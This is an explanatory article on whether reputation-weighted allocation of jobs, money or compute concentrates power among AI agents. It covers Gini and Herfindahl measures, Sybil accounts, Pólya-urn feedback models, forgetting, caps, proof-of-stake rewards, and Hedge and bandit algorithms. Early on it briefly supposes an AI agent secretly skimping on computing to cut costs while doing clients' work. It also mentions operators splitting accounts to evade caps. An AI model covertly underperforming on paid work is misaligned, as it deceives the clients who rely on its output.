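# Do reputation-weighted resource allocation schemes concentrate power in a few AI agents?

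## What reputation-weighted allocation is and how concentration is measured

Reputation-weighted allocation is a rule that gives AI agents with higher reputation scores more jobs, money, computing power or attention. An AI agent here is a program built on an AI model that plans and acts over several steps, often with access to tools, accounts or money. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and can change it or shut it down. A reputation score is a public number that summarises an agent's record and helps others predict how it will perform.

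Under reputation-weighted allocation, a good score brings an agent more work, the work brings more ratings, and those ratings may raise the score further. Over many rounds, a few agents might end up with nearly all the work. Whether this happens depends largely on how the score counts past work and how steeply the rule favours high scores.

Platforms rate agents because a client cannot see how able a stranger is, which economists call adverse selection, and often cannot watch how honestly the stranger works once hired, which they call moral hazard. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, argue that adverse selection will affect markets for AI agents too, since benchmark results are a limited guide to real work. They are less sure about moral hazard, though one example would be an agent that skimps on computing to save costs. A public score helps with both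 problems because it carries information about ability and gives the agent's operator something to lose. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, made much the same case for early auction sites, where traders who expected no later consequences had more reason to cheat. A platform that scrapped its scores to prevent concentration would lose these benefits.

### One turn of the loop

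A turn starts with the scores that the platform publishes. The platform, or the clients who read the scores, then divide the available work. In the simplest version each agent's share is

share of agent i = Rᵢ^γ / (R₁^γ + R₂^γ + … + Rₙ^γ)

where R is the reputation score and γ is the feedback exponent, the power to which the rule raises scores before it divides the resource. Take two agents with scores of 0.75 and 0.5. With γ = 1 they split the work 60 to 40. With γ = 2 the split is about 69 to 31, and with γ = 0 the scores make no difference at all. The agents do the work, the clients rate it, and the platform folds the ratings into new scores, which open the next turn.

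Few real platforms use a formula this simple. Clients usually pick from a ranked list, and price also matters, as it does in the simulated job market that Chiu and colleagues built. The loop can also run through the quality of the work. An agent may learn on the job, or its operator may spend the earnings on a better model, and the better work then raises the agent's next score.

In human markets, limited working hours slow this loop, since a popular freelancer eventually has to turn clients away. That limit is weak for AI agents because, as Chiu and colleagues point out, an operator can replicate an agent and have it perform many jobs at once. The leading agent can therefore accept every job it is in a position to win.

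### Volume-based and average-based scores

A volume-based score grows with every success. Examples include upvote totals, review counts and amounts of staked tokens. Jøsang (2007), in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, gives eBay's scheme of the time as the standard case. That scheme subtracted a seller's negative ratings from their positive ratings over their whole history. A current example among AI agents is "karma" on Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for agents that opened in January 2026. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) describes karma as a cumulative reputation score.

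An average-based score estimates quality per job, and does not grow merely because an agent does more work. The plain mean rating is the familiar version, but it treats an agent with one perfect job as better than an agent with 99 good jobs in 100. The Beta formula repairs this:

R = (r + Wa) / (r + s + W)

Here r is the number of successes and s the number of failures. The base rate a is the score an agent gets before anyone has rated it, and the prior weight W is the number of imaginary past jobs that this starting score counts for. The name comes from the Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a success rate, and R is the distribution's mean. Jøsang and Ismail's original version is equivalent to W = 2 and a = 0.5, which starts every agent with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. An agent with 8 successes and 2 failures scores (8 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 0.75,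 and a newcomer scores 1/2 = 0.5.

The choice between the two families strongly affects the loop, as an example shows. Suppose the veteran with the 8 successes and the newcomer each succeed at three jobs in four. The platform divides twenty new jobs in proportion to their Beta scores, so the veteran gets 12 and the newcomer 8. If both succeed at exactly that rate, the veteran's new score is 18/24 = 0.75 and the newcomer's is 7/10 = 0.70. The gap shrinks from 0.25 to 0.05 in one turn.

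If the platform instead counts successes and gives everyone one free point, the veteran starts with 9 points and the newcomer with 1. The veteran then gets 18 of the 20 jobs. On average the totals rise to 22.5 and 2.5, so the veteran still has 90% of the points, though the two are equally good. Without the free point, the newcomer would never get a job and so could never build a record, which is the most extreme form of the cold start problem.

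Average-based scores can also favor agents with long records. The Beta score does this slightly, giving 0.79 for 80 successes and 20 failures but 0.75 for 8 and 2, though the success rate is the same. More importantly, clients can see how many ratings a score is based on and may take that into account. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) presents an economic model of agent markets that separates the level of a reputation from its maturity, meaning the amount of evidence behind it. It assumes that demand rises, or at least does not fall, as either increases. To the extent that clients behave this way, a platform that shows a review count next to an average score is running a partly volume-based system, even if its formula uses only the average.

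The formula's settings can also favour newcomers or veterans. A platform can set the base rate a to the community average, or deliberately above or below it, and Jøsang notes that this makes entry easier or harder. With a = 0.2 instead of 0.5, the newcomer in the example starts at 0.2 against the veteran's 0.70, and its first share of the work drops from 40% to about 22%. In many versions, the platform also multiplies all old evidence by a forgetting factor λ, between 0 and 1, at each update. With λ = 0.9 and one job per period, a record of any length counts for at most ten jobs, which limits how much a long history protects the agents who arrived first.

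### Three measures of concentration

Suppose four agents hold 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent of the jobs on a platform. The Gini coefficient measures how unequal these holdings are. It takes the difference between every pair of holders and compares the average difference with the mean holding:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

where xᵢ is what agent i holds, n is the number of agents and x̄ is the mean. The leader differs by 60 from each of the other three, and the double sum counts each pair twice, so it comes to 360. The denominator is 2 × 16 × 25 = 800, and the Gini is 0.45. It is 0 when all have the same and approaches 1 when one agent in a large population has everything. In small populations it cannot get that far (with four agents the ceiling is 0.75), and a second version of the formula corrects for this by dividing by n(n − 1) where the first has n². Ray (2021), in *Notes on "Notes on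 the Gini Coefficient(s)"*, sets out both. The second version gives 0.60 for the same four agents, so it is worth checking which one a study used before comparing numbers.

The Herfindahl index is the sum of the squared shares, which here is 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.52. Its inverse, about 1.9, is the number of equal-sized holders that would produce the same index. Competition authorities use a scale up to 10,000, on which this market would score 5,200; older US guidelines classed anything above 2,500 as highly concentrated. The top share is the fraction held by the largest holder, or the largest few combined, and here the largest has 70%.

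These measures can disagree badly. If one agent holds everything and is the only agent in the data, the Gini is 0 because there is no other agent to compare it with. *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?* (2025) uses this case to argue that the Gini measures inequality and should not be used as a measure of centralisation. The Gini is also fairly insensitive to a few enormous holders. *Beware the Gini Index! A New Inequality Measure* (2021) compares an exponential distribution, whose extremes are mild, with a Pareto distribution whose extremes are so large that its variance is infinite, and both have a Gini of 0.5. A Gini reported without a top share is therefore weak evidence about whether a few agents dominate.

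### Idle and fake accounts

The Gini depends heavily on which accounts are counted. In *SoK*, a survey of how researchers measure control over blockchains, Ovezik, Karakostas and colleagues (2025) show that holdings of 3, 2 and 1 have a Gini of 0.22, and that adding an empty account raises it to 0.42. In the four-agent example, adding 96 idle accounts would raise the Gini from 0.45 to 0.98 without changing the allocation of jobs. The Herfindahl index and the largest agent's share would stay the same, but the share held by a percentage of accounts, such as the top 1%, would change because that group grows as empty accounts are added.

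Fake accounts are harder to deal with because they can push measured concentration up or down. Sybil identities are multiple accounts that one party runs as if they were separate participants. If the 70% agent's operator spreads its jobs over seven accounts of 10% each, the platform seems to have ten equal agents, and all three measures fall. Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues (2026) show in *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* that splitting can also raise measured inequality, so the measured figure is not even a lower bound. If two people have 10 each and one splits the money into accounts of 9 and 1, the Gini rises from 0 to 0.30. They also prove that no measure can be immune to Sybil identities if it falls whenever a richer holder gives to a poorer one without the two changing places. That property is close to what people mean by a measure of inequality, so a different formula will not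 solve the problem.

It helps to group accounts by their real controller before calculating concentration. Ovezik and colleagues found that most earlier blockchain studies skipped this step, and that the Herfindahl index for Bitcoin holdings rose when they grouped accounts this way. The issue is significant for AI agents. In a public blockchain registry of agents, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers as Sybils, depending on the chain.

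### Accounts, operators and models

Grouping accounts by controller assumes that controllers are the right thing to count, and sometimes they are not. In the example of ten accounts with 10% of the jobs each, one operator runs seven accounts and three other operators run one each. If nine of the ten accounts also run on the same underlying AI model, the largest share is 70% when grouped by operator but 90% when grouped by model.

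| Unit of counting | Shares (%) | Gini | Herfindahl index | Top share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent accounts | ten shares of 10 | 0 | 0.10 | 10% |
| Operators | 70, 10, 10, 10 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 70% |
| Models | 90, 10 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 90% |

All the rows describe the same hundred jobs. From the operator row to the model row, the Gini falls while the other two measures rise. Which row matters depends on the concern. Operators collect the money and decide what the agents do, so they are the natural unit for questions about wealth and control. But a flaw in the shared model could spoil 90 of the 100 jobs, no matter how many operators there are.

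Public data mostly describe accounts. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reports that an agent on Moltbook can link its account to a human operator but does not have to, so an outsider cannot reliably reconstruct the operator-level figures. In the markets that Gatta and colleagues model, a controller can also abandon an identity with a damaged reputation and return under a new one, which would look in the data like one agent failing and another entering.

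### Activity, resources and power

People often conflate three claims that need separate evidence: that some agents are much more active than others, that some receive much more, and that some gain power over the rest. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) measured a Gini coefficient of 0.60 for posting and 0.99 for upvotes received during Moltbook's first twelve days, so attention was far more concentrated than activity. The data exclude accounts that never posted or commented. Moltbook had more than 1.5 million reported sign-ups but only about 15,000 active accounts, so including the inactive ones would push both figures close to 1 and nearly erase the difference between them. *Form Without Function* (2026) found almost no link between activity and reward on the same platform, with a correlation of only 0.05 between an account's karma and its total actions.

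A system can have many active participants and still distribute resources unevenly. In blockchains that select block producers by computing power, Ovezik and colleagues found that the number of participants and the evenness of their shares were distinct signals.

None of these measures captures power. An agent or operator has power over others when it can decide what happens to them whether or not they agree. Some systems have rules that turn a share into this kind of control. In a blockchain, a party with a majority of block production can spend the same coins twice, which is why Ovezik and colleagues also report the smallest number of parties that together hold more than half. An agent with 70% of the translation jobs on a marketplace doesn't have this control over its clients if they can easily hire someone else. Even with hardly any income, an agent could have a lot of power if its ratings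 decided other agents' scores.

### Ability or a head start

A figure of 70% can arise whether or not anything has gone wrong. The leading agent may simply be the best, in which case the scores have done what clients wanted. Or all four agents may be equally good, and the leader may have started a month earlier. Sociologists call the second pattern the Matthew effect, in which recognised people, or here agents, receive more recognition and resources than less well-known equals. The Gini, the Herfindahl index and the top share are the same in both cases.

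Telling the effect of skill apart from that of a feedback loop requires evidence of skill that does not come from the score itself. The designers of a simulation set each agent's skill and can look it up, but such evidence is hard to get on a live platform, and join dates alone are not enough. Price and colleagues found that accounts which joined Moltbook early had collected many more upvotes, and they suggest a "rich get richer" effect. But they had not corrected for time on the site, and an account with twice as many days would collect about twice as many upvotes even without a feedback loop.

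An agent that gets early work by luck may also become better than its rivals, because it learns from the work or because its operator spends the earnings on a stronger model. Testing its skill at that point would make the whole lead look like merit. Only a measurement of skill from before the first jobs were assigned would show where the lead came from.

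## Mathematical models: when past success produces a monopoly

In a mathematical model, the modeller sets each agent's ability, so it is easy to tell ability from a head start, which is hard on a live platform. The standard model is the urn model, named after an older version with coloured balls. Each agent starts with a score of 1. Jobs arrive one at a time, and agent i gets the next one with a probability proportional to Rᵢ^γ, its score raised to the feedback exponent. That agent's score then rises by 1. This is reputation-weighted allocation with a volume-based score, in the simple case where every job succeeds. The results below do not carry over to average-based scores.

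### Equally good agents

If two equally good agents have scores of 2 and 1, the leader has 0.667 of the points. With γ = 1, it gets the next job with probability 2/3, and its expected share afterwards is unchanged at (2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 2) / 4 = 0.667. With γ = 2, the probability is 4/5 and its expected share rises to 0.70. With γ = 0.5, the probability is about 0.59 and its expected share falls to 0.646.

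Oliveira's *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* credits Drinea, Frieze and Mitzenmacher with proving that, in the long run, all shares become equal when γ is below 1, and one agent ends up with all but a negligible fraction when γ is above 1. Khanin and Khanin proved the stronger result that, when γ is above 1, a single agent gets every job from some point on.

Agents' shares can take a very long time to become equal. *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (Gottfried and Grosskinsky, 2023) reviews a result showing that, for γ between 0.5 and 1, the gap between an agent's share and an equal share shrinks as t^(−(1−γ)), where t is the number of jobs so far. At γ = 0.9, halving the gap takes about 1,000 times as many jobs. *Avoiding defeat in a balls-in-bins process with feedback* explains that when γ is above 0.5 but no higher than 1, no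 agent gets a monopoly, but one of two agents eventually stays ahead for good. Seeing the same agent stay at the top of a ranking is therefore weak evidence that a platform is becoming more concentrated.

At γ = 1, the case Pólya studied, an agent's expected share never changes, but its actual share moves around a lot at first. It then settles, because each new job is a smaller part of the total. If two agents start with one point each, every final split is equally likely, and one time in five the leader ends up with more than 90%. *Weighing the "Heaviest" Polya Urn* (Chen, 2014) shows that the leader's expected final share among n agents is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) / n, or about 29% for 10 agents and 5% for 100. In Chen's simulations, this formula was already a good approximation after a few thousand jobs.

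The Gini coefficient for those 100 agents would average about 0.5 (an original calculation from the same model). That is a lot of inequality for equally good agents, and luck alone produces it. Higher starting scores reduce the inequality. If two agents each start with 100 points instead of 1, the standard deviation of the final share is only about 3.5 percentage points.

### Why the change comes at 1

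The proof of monopoly is short. Give each agent its own clock, and let an agent with score k wait a random time, on average 1/k^γ, for its next job. The order in which jobs arrive then has the same probabilities as in the urn. The expected time an agent needs to collect infinitely many jobs is

1 + 1/2^γ + 1/3^γ + 1/4^γ + …

For γ = 2 this sum is about 1.64, so each agent would get infinitely many jobs within a finite time. The first agent to reach that point does so while its rivals still have only finitely many. For γ = 1 the sum is infinite, so no agent gets infinitely many jobs in a finite time, and every agent keeps getting jobs forever.

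This test also works for other feedback rules if one replaces k^γ with the weight that the rule gives to a score of k and checks whether the sum of the inverse weights is finite. *Fixation of leadership in non-Markovian growth processes* (2024) extends the test to rules with random weights and proves that the probability of monopoly is always either 0 or 1, although who gets the monopoly remains random.

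A monopoly can still be slow to form. Oliveira shows for two agents that, after t jobs, the chance that the trailing agent still holds a fixed share of them, say 40%, falls as t^(1−γ). Ten times as many jobs cut that chance by 90% when γ = 2, but by only about 20% when γ = 1.1. For years, a platform with an exponent slightly above 1 could therefore look like one with an exponent of exactly 1.

Once a lead does appear on a large platform, it tends to last. Oliveira finds that an agent with 52% of a large total will almost certainly never drop to 51%. Even with a small lead, such as 104 to 96, the leader has about an 84% chance of winning everything when γ = 2, according to a formula that Gottfried and Grosskinsky cite.

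Softmax, a common choice rule in machine learning, gives each agent a weight that grows exponentially with its score, faster than any power of the score. If a platform applied softmax to raw totals, with weights of e^R, and three agents had scores of 6, 4 and 4, the leader would have a 65% to 71% chance of getting every job from then on, by Gottfried and Grosskinsky's bounds.

### Newcomers

The urn model has a fixed set of agents, but real platforms keep gaining new ones. Herbert Simon in 1955, Derek de Solla Price in 1976, and Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert in 1999 studied versions with steady growth, applying them to subjects such as city sizes, citations and web links. Barabási and Albert gave the process its current name, preferential attachment.

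Suppose γ = 1, each newcomer arrives with one point, and the platform awards m more points for every newcomer. The fraction of agents with score k then falls roughly as the power law k^(−(2 + 1/m)), so most agents have low scores and a few have very high ones. For other values of γ, the distribution need not be a power law.

Agents that arrive early have a large advantage, even though every agent is equally good. The first 1% of agents held all the points when they were the only ones on the platform, and their share declines slowly as others join. The growth equation gives them an expected share of 0.01^(1/(m+1)) by the time they are 1% of the population, which is 63% of all points when m = 9. No single agent has a monopoly, and each early agent's share keeps falling as the platform grows, but with m = 9, tenfold growth cuts it by only about a fifth.

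### Better and worse agents

Now suppose one agent succeeds at 88% of its jobs and the other at 80%, and only successes earn a point. The next point goes to agent i with probability proportional to qᵢRᵢ^γ, where qᵢ is the agent's success rate, which mathematicians call "fitness". At equal scores, the better agent is therefore 10% more likely than the other to earn the next point. The table gives the long-run split of points when both start with one point. The last column is an original calculation based on the regimes that Gottfried and Grosskinsky describe.

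| γ | Equally good agents | One agent 10% better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 to 50 | 55 to 45 |
| 0.9 | 50 to 50, very slowly | 72 to 28 |
| 1 | Any split, all equally likely | The better agent approaches 100%, very slowly |
| 2 | One takes nearly all; each has a 50% chance | One takes nearly all; the better agent has a 55% chance |

At γ = 1 the better agent is certain to win eventually, but this happens too slowly to be a strong argument for proportional allocation. The weaker agent's score grows roughly as the better agent's score to the power 1/1.1, so the ratio of the weaker score to the better one halves only when the better agent's score has grown about 2,000-fold. After a million points, the weaker agent is still ahead about 22% of the time.

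At γ = 2, the outcome depends mostly on luck. The weaker agent has a 45% chance of ending up with nearly every job, and a longer history does not change that. Exponential weights are worse. Gottfried and Grosskinsky show that when starting scores are large, the agent with the highest score wins even if its rivals are better.

An exponent below 1 therefore has advantages when agents are moderately unequal. It gives the better agent more of the work but not all of it, and early luck does not affect the long-run split.

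### Minimum shares, forgetting and caps

Platform designers can weaken the loop in several ways. The figures below on minimum shares, forgetting and caps are original calculations from the urn model unless a paper is named as the source.

**Minimum shares.** Suppose a platform divides a fraction ε of its jobs equally among n agents and the rest in proportion to score (γ = 1). An agent with a share s of the points gets the next job with probability (1 − ε)s + ε/n. After t jobs, the next job closes, on average, a fraction ε/t of the gap between s and an equal share, so the gap shrinks as t^(−ε). At ε = 0.1, the total number of jobs must grow by a factor of 2^10, or about 1,000, to halve the gap. A platform that introduced the guarantee after its first 1,000 jobs would reach that point at about its millionth job.

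The guarantee also gives work immediately to a newcomer without a record. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 1, it keeps small differences in quality from producing a monopoly, and the two agents from the table settle at about 70% and 30% of the points. With γ = 2, the same guarantee is too weak, and even two equally good agents end up at about 95% and 5%. The platform would have to divide at least half of all jobs equally to bring them back to an even split.

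**Forgetting.** Under purely proportional allocation with no minimum share, discounting old successes makes monopoly certain. This hurts newcomers, even though discounting also prevents veterans from relying on their past successes.

To see why, suppose the platform multiplies all scores by λ before adding each new point. The total settles at 1/(1 − λ), which is 100 points for λ = 0.99. An agent with share s moves to λs + (1 − λ) if it gets the next job, which happens with probability s, and to λs if it does not. Its expected new share is λs + (1 − λ)s = s. The share is therefore a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. A martingale that stays between fixed limits must eventually converge. But with forgetting, the steps do not shrink over time. Each job moves the share about 1% of the way towards 0 or 1, so the share can converge only to 0 or 1.

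Without forgetting, an agent's share s changes by less and less with each job and can settle at any level, so the same rule produces lasting inequality but no monopoly. Faster forgetting brings monopoly sooner. The expected value of s(1 − s), which is zero under monopoly, halves about every 70 jobs with λ = 0.9 and about every 6,900 jobs with λ = 0.99. An agent's chance of becoming the monopolist equals its initial share.

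Pemantle and Skyrms note in *Network formation by reinforcement learning* that the general result follows from an earlier theorem of Herman Rubin: if Pólya's urn discounts the past, every draw after some point is the same colour.

Pemantle and Skyrms also show that a proof of what eventually happens can be irrelevant in practice. In their model, six agents repeatedly choose partners for groups of three. They prove that if the agents forget any of the past, the population always splits into closed cliques eventually. When agents forgot 40% of the past at each step, 994 of 1,000 simulations had split after a million steps. At 30% only 13 had, and at 20% none had. *Time to absorption in discounted reinforcement models* explains why. If something pulls the system towards a balanced state, the wait before it leaves that state for good grows exponentially as forgetting gets slower, and can easily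 exceed any realistic time horizon. Proportional allocation has no such pull, so the wait is much shorter.

This suggests combining the two remedies. With λ = 0.99 and a guaranteed minimum share of ε = 0.1, the expected gap between two equally good agents halves about every 700 jobs, however old the platform is, because forgetting limits the weight of old history. The guarantee prevents the monopoly that forgetting alone would eventually produce, so the agents' shares instead vary around 50% with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points.

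How a platform words the guarantee matters when agents differ in quality. *Reinforcement with Fading Memories* (Xu and Yun, 2019) models a consumer who chooses among service providers roughly in proportion to remembered good experiences, which fade over time. This model also has a floor, but it only lifts providers whose score has dropped below it. In one example, four providers produce good experiences at rates of 8, 6, 4 and 2, and the floor is 0.5. If the consumer reconsiders often relative to how fast memories fade, the best provider gets 81% of the choices and the others get 6% each. Raising the second provider's rate from 6 to 7.9 would not change these shares. If the consumer rarely reconsiders, the split is more even, at 37, 29, 21 and 13%.

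In that model, an agent just above the floor gets no help. Dividing some of the jobs equally constantly pulls every agent towards the middle, so it can hold a slightly weaker agent at 30%.

**Caps.** A platform can also stop counting points above some maximum. Once two agents have both reached the cap, they split new jobs equally, and the gap between their shares of all points earned halves each time that total doubles. With a 10% minimum share, the total has to grow a thousandfold to halve the gap. A newcomer with one point competing against a veteran at a cap of 100 would reach the cap after the platform had assigned about 620 jobs, on average.

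The weakness of a cap is that it applies to accounts rather than operators. If one operator runs seven accounts at the cap and another runs one, the first gets seven of every eight jobs. The cap therefore gives an operator who would otherwise have had one large account a reason to split it into Sybil identities.

### The Deliberative Curation protocol

*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes a system in which AI agents discuss and vote on what to accept into a shared knowledge base, and agents with better reputations have heavier votes. Johnson gives an explicitly informal argument that the Gini coefficient of reputation stays bounded if all agents are honest. The argument relies on the system's decay of old evidence, its bonus for agents that join the discussion before a vote, and its cap on voting weight.

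The claim about decay is doubtful. The protocol uses a Beta score, and decay shrinks an agent's recorded successes and failures by the same factor. Johnson points out that this leaves an inactive agent's expected reputation unchanged and only makes it less certain. Voting weight depends on expected reputation, not certainty, so decay would not reduce the influence an inactive veteran gets from reputation. The forgetting result above does not apply either, because a score based on an average cannot grow without limit. That limit probably does more than decay to keep reputations close together.

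The cap limits each identity's influence, but Johnson concedes that an adversary can get around it by spreading influence over several identities that each stay below the maximum, and that creating agent identities takes almost no resources. New identities start with the minimum weight and have to earn more, which slows this down, but Johnson considers it a weak barrier against a patient adversary. The protocol also does not stop agents with larger computing budgets from taking part more often and gaining more influence.

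Johnson tested parts of the protocol in a simulation with 100 rule-based agents, 500 rounds and 30 runs per setting. The Gini coefficient of reputation was 0.105 with moderate numbers of bad actors and 0.120 with many. Under majority voting, where reputation had no effect on votes, the figures were 0.107 and 0.120, so weighting votes by reputation barely changed how concentrated reputation was in this setup. Removing a limit on reputation farming raised the Gini to 0.124 and 0.143. These Ginis measure inequality in reputation scores, which range from 0 to 1, and do not show how unequally an allocation rule would divide work or money. A rule with a high exponent could turn small differences in score into large differences in allocation.

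### Proof-of-stake rewards

For most platforms the exponent is unknown, but in some blockchains the rules set it. Under proof of stake, the system randomly picks who adds the next block, and each participant's chance is proportional to the tokens they have staked. The winner receives new tokens. If these are added to the winner's stake, the process is an urn with γ = 1.

Fanti, Kogan and colleagues (2018) analysed this case in *Compounding of Wealth in Proof-of-Stake Cryptocurrencies*. A participant's expected share stays constant, so the average doesn't reveal a problem, but the spread of possible outcomes can be huge. Their example is a proof-of-stake system with Bitcoin's early parameters (an initial pool of 50 coins and a reward of 50 coins per block), so the first reward is as large as the whole initial stake. For someone who starts with a third of the coins, the final share follows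 a Beta distribution with parameters 1/3 and 2/3, which puts most of its weight near 0 and 1. That person has about an 18% chance of ending up with less than 1% of the stake.

They measure fairness as the variance of the final share divided by the largest possible variance. In this example the measure is 0.5. They prove that a geometric reward schedule minimises it for a fixed total payout. Under this schedule, each reward is a constant fraction of the current stake, so rewards start small and grow. Over 1,000 blocks, this cuts the measure to 0.05. For the participant with a third of the coins, the standard deviation falls from about 33 percentage points to about 11.

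A large initial pool also helps. By the paper's formula, if each constant reward is 1% of the initial stake, the measure stays below 0.01 however long the system runs. An agent platform could do the equivalent by giving every agent a substantial starting score, so that each early job has little effect.

Participants can reduce their risk by pooling their stakes and sharing the rewards. If everybody joined one pool, nobody's share would change. But the pool acts as a single node, so pooling evens out income while putting more block production in one place.

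Fanti and colleagues assume that everyone reinvests all rewards and that no stake enters or leaves during the period. Most of their results also assume honest behaviour. When they added participants who strategically withhold blocks, compounding made the attacks more profitable, and geometric rewards did not fix this. Some AI networks, such as Bittensor, also use stake to divide rewards, but their rules include steps that this model leaves out.

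### Estimating the exponent

Nearly everything in these models depends on the exponent γ, but its value for a real platform cannot be derived from them. When clients choose from a ranked list, γ depends on how they respond to scores, which the platform's rules don't specify. Gottfried and Grosskinsky describe feedback functions as hypothetical constructions that "can barely be measured in real systems".

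Values of γ just above and just below 1 lead to opposite outcomes in the long run, but they are hard to tell apart from 1. Suppose an agent has 70% of the points against a single rival. It should get 70% of the next jobs if γ = 1, 71.7% if γ = 1.1 and 68.2% if γ = 0.9. Telling 1.1 or 0.9 from 1 takes between two and three thousand jobs, even if the scores barely change in the meantime.

More jobs would not solve the problem if the agents might differ in quality. If γ = 1 and clients chose the leader 10% more often than a rival with the same score, the leader would get 72.0% of the jobs, very close to its predicted share with γ = 1.1 and equally good agents. To separate the two explanations, a researcher needs to measure quality independently, or give randomly chosen agents a head start and see whether it grows.

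## Economic and learning theory: when favouring the best agent is efficient, and when it shuts out newcomers

When one agent is better than the rest, concentration can be good for clients, because every job that goes to another agent risks a worse result. Learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies decisions based on accumulating data, shows how a platform can shift work to the best agent while losing little in the process. But the guarantee of small losses depends on a condition that most hiring does not meet.

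### The Hedge algorithm

Suppose a platform asks several advisers the same yes-or-no question each day, follows one of them, and learns the right answer in the evening. The advisers could be AI agents that forecast whether a delivery will be late. A standard way to choose among them is the multiplicative weights algorithm, and its best-known version is Hedge. In the form given by the textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019), every adviser starts with a weight of 1, and the platform picks one with a probability proportional to its weight. Once the answer is in, the platform multiplies every adviser's weight by e^(−η × loss), where the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. After any number of rounds,

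weight of adviser i = exp(−ηLᵢ)

where Lᵢ is the adviser's total past loss and η is the learning rate, which sets how harshly the platform punishes an error.

If one adviser is right 80% of the time and another 70%, they will have made about 20 and 30 errors after 100 rounds. With η = 0.2, the better adviser's weight is then e² ≈ 7.4 times the other's, or about 88% of the total. After 200 rounds, its share is about 98%.

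Regret is the platform's expected number of errors minus the number made by the best single adviser, which nobody could have identified in advance. With N advisers and T rounds,

regret ≤ ln N / η + ηT / 8

a bound that follows from a more general theorem in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)* (2012). The ln N / η part is the price of finding the best adviser, and harsher punishment lowers it. The ηT / 8 part is the price of overreacting to luck, and harsher punishment raises it. In the example the bound is about 6 errors, and the platform would in fact make only about 3 more than the better adviser.

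With the best choice of η, the bound is √(T ln N / 2). For two advisers and 10,000 rounds, that is 59 errors, or 0.6% of the rounds. With 1,000 advisers it is only about three times as large, so a platform can start with many untested advisers. The bound also holds for any pattern of errors, even one that an adversary chooses to make the platform perform badly.

The proof uses the sum of the advisers' weights, which starts at N. If the platform's expected loss in a round is ℓ, that round multiplies the sum by at most exp(−ηℓ + η²/8). The sum cannot fall below the best adviser's own weight, exp(−ηL*), where L* is that adviser's cumulative loss. So the platform cannot keep losing much more than the best adviser, and taking logarithms gives the bound.

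### Why the platform must score everyone

In the urn model, softmax on raw totals, a form of exponential weighting, could give one agent every job from some point on. Hedge uses the same kind of formula safely because the platform scores every adviser in every round, whether or not it followed the advice. An adviser with 1% of the weight gets as many scores as the leader. A volume-based score also does no harm here, because every adviser has had the same number of rounds, so totals and averages rank them the same way.

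Forecasting can meet this condition, but hiring usually can't, because nobody knows how well the translators who weren't hired would have done the job. A platform could send each job to all its agents and score every result, but with 50 agents it would pay for 50 translations to use one. Giving all agents the same test tasks from time to time is cheaper, and works to the extent that the tests resemble the real jobs.

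### When the best adviser changes

Hedge weights advisers by their entire record, so it adapts slowly when abilities change. Suppose the two advisers swap abilities after 1,000 rounds. The old leader has by then made about 100 fewer errors, so the new best adviser needs roughly another 1,000 rounds to catch up, even though the platform scores both throughout.

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, dealt with this problem, and *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) credits them with being the first to consider it. Their fixed-share rule adds a step after each Hedge update. Once the weights have been scaled to add up to 1, each becomes

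new weight = α/N + (1 − α) × (weight after the Hedge update)

so no adviser's weight ever falls below α/N. At α = 0 this is plain Hedge, and at α = 1 all weights stay equal. Unlike a guaranteed minimum share of the jobs, the rule changes the weights that the next round starts from, so a recovering adviser can build on them.

A very small α is enough. With α = 0.001 and η = 0.2, the leader in the example still holds about 98% of the weight before the swap, but the new best adviser overtakes it after about 150 rounds instead of 1,000 (an original calculation that assumes each adviser errs at exactly its average rate). A scheme can therefore concentrate weight in one adviser at any one time and still let a new leader take over, at least with full feedback.

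### When the platform sees only the chosen agent

Learning theorists call the harder case a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, because a gambler learns only about the machine he plays. Here the platform has to choose between using the agent that looks best (exploitation) and trying another to learn more about it (exploration).

Always picking the agent with the best average can permanently shut out a better agent after one bad job. Suppose the 80% and 70% agents each do one trial job. There is a 0.2 × 0.7 = 14% chance that the better agent fails and the other succeeds, which makes their averages 0 and 1. The weaker agent's average can never fall back to 0, so the better agent never gets another job that could correct its score. This doesn't depend on the urn model's volume feedback, because the score is an average.

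Adding trial jobs only slowly reduces the risk that clients overlook a better agent. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) models clients who each see all past reviews, pick one of two options and leave a review. If clients simply follow the averages and the options are close in quality, the probability that nobody ever picks the better one is at least on the order of 1/√N₀, where N₀ is the number of initial reviews of each option. Quadrupling N₀ therefore only halves this lower bound. Cautious clients, who mark down options with few reviews, do no better. But if even a small fraction of clients are optimists, who mark up options with few reviews, the expected losses can be far smaller.

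Standard bandit algorithms build in this optimism. UCB1, for example, adds a bonus to each agent's average success rate, and the bonus shrinks as the agent does more jobs. If the bonus is √(1/n) after n jobs, a veteran with 80 successes in 100 jobs scores 0.80 + 0.10 = 0.90, while a newcomer with 2 successes in 4 scores 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00 and gets the next job. If the newcomer fails that job, its score drops to about 0.85 and the veteran ranks first again. In the full algorithm, the bonus also grows slowly with the total number of jobs across all agents, so an agent that has waited long enough gets another chance.

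Thompson sampling, another standard algorithm, uses the same Beta distribution as the Beta reputation score. It draws a random success rate from each agent's distribution and hires the agent with the highest draw. A newcomer with no record would beat a veteran with 80 successes and 20 failures about 21% of the time. That chance rises to 37% after one success and falls to about 4% after one failure, but it never reaches zero.

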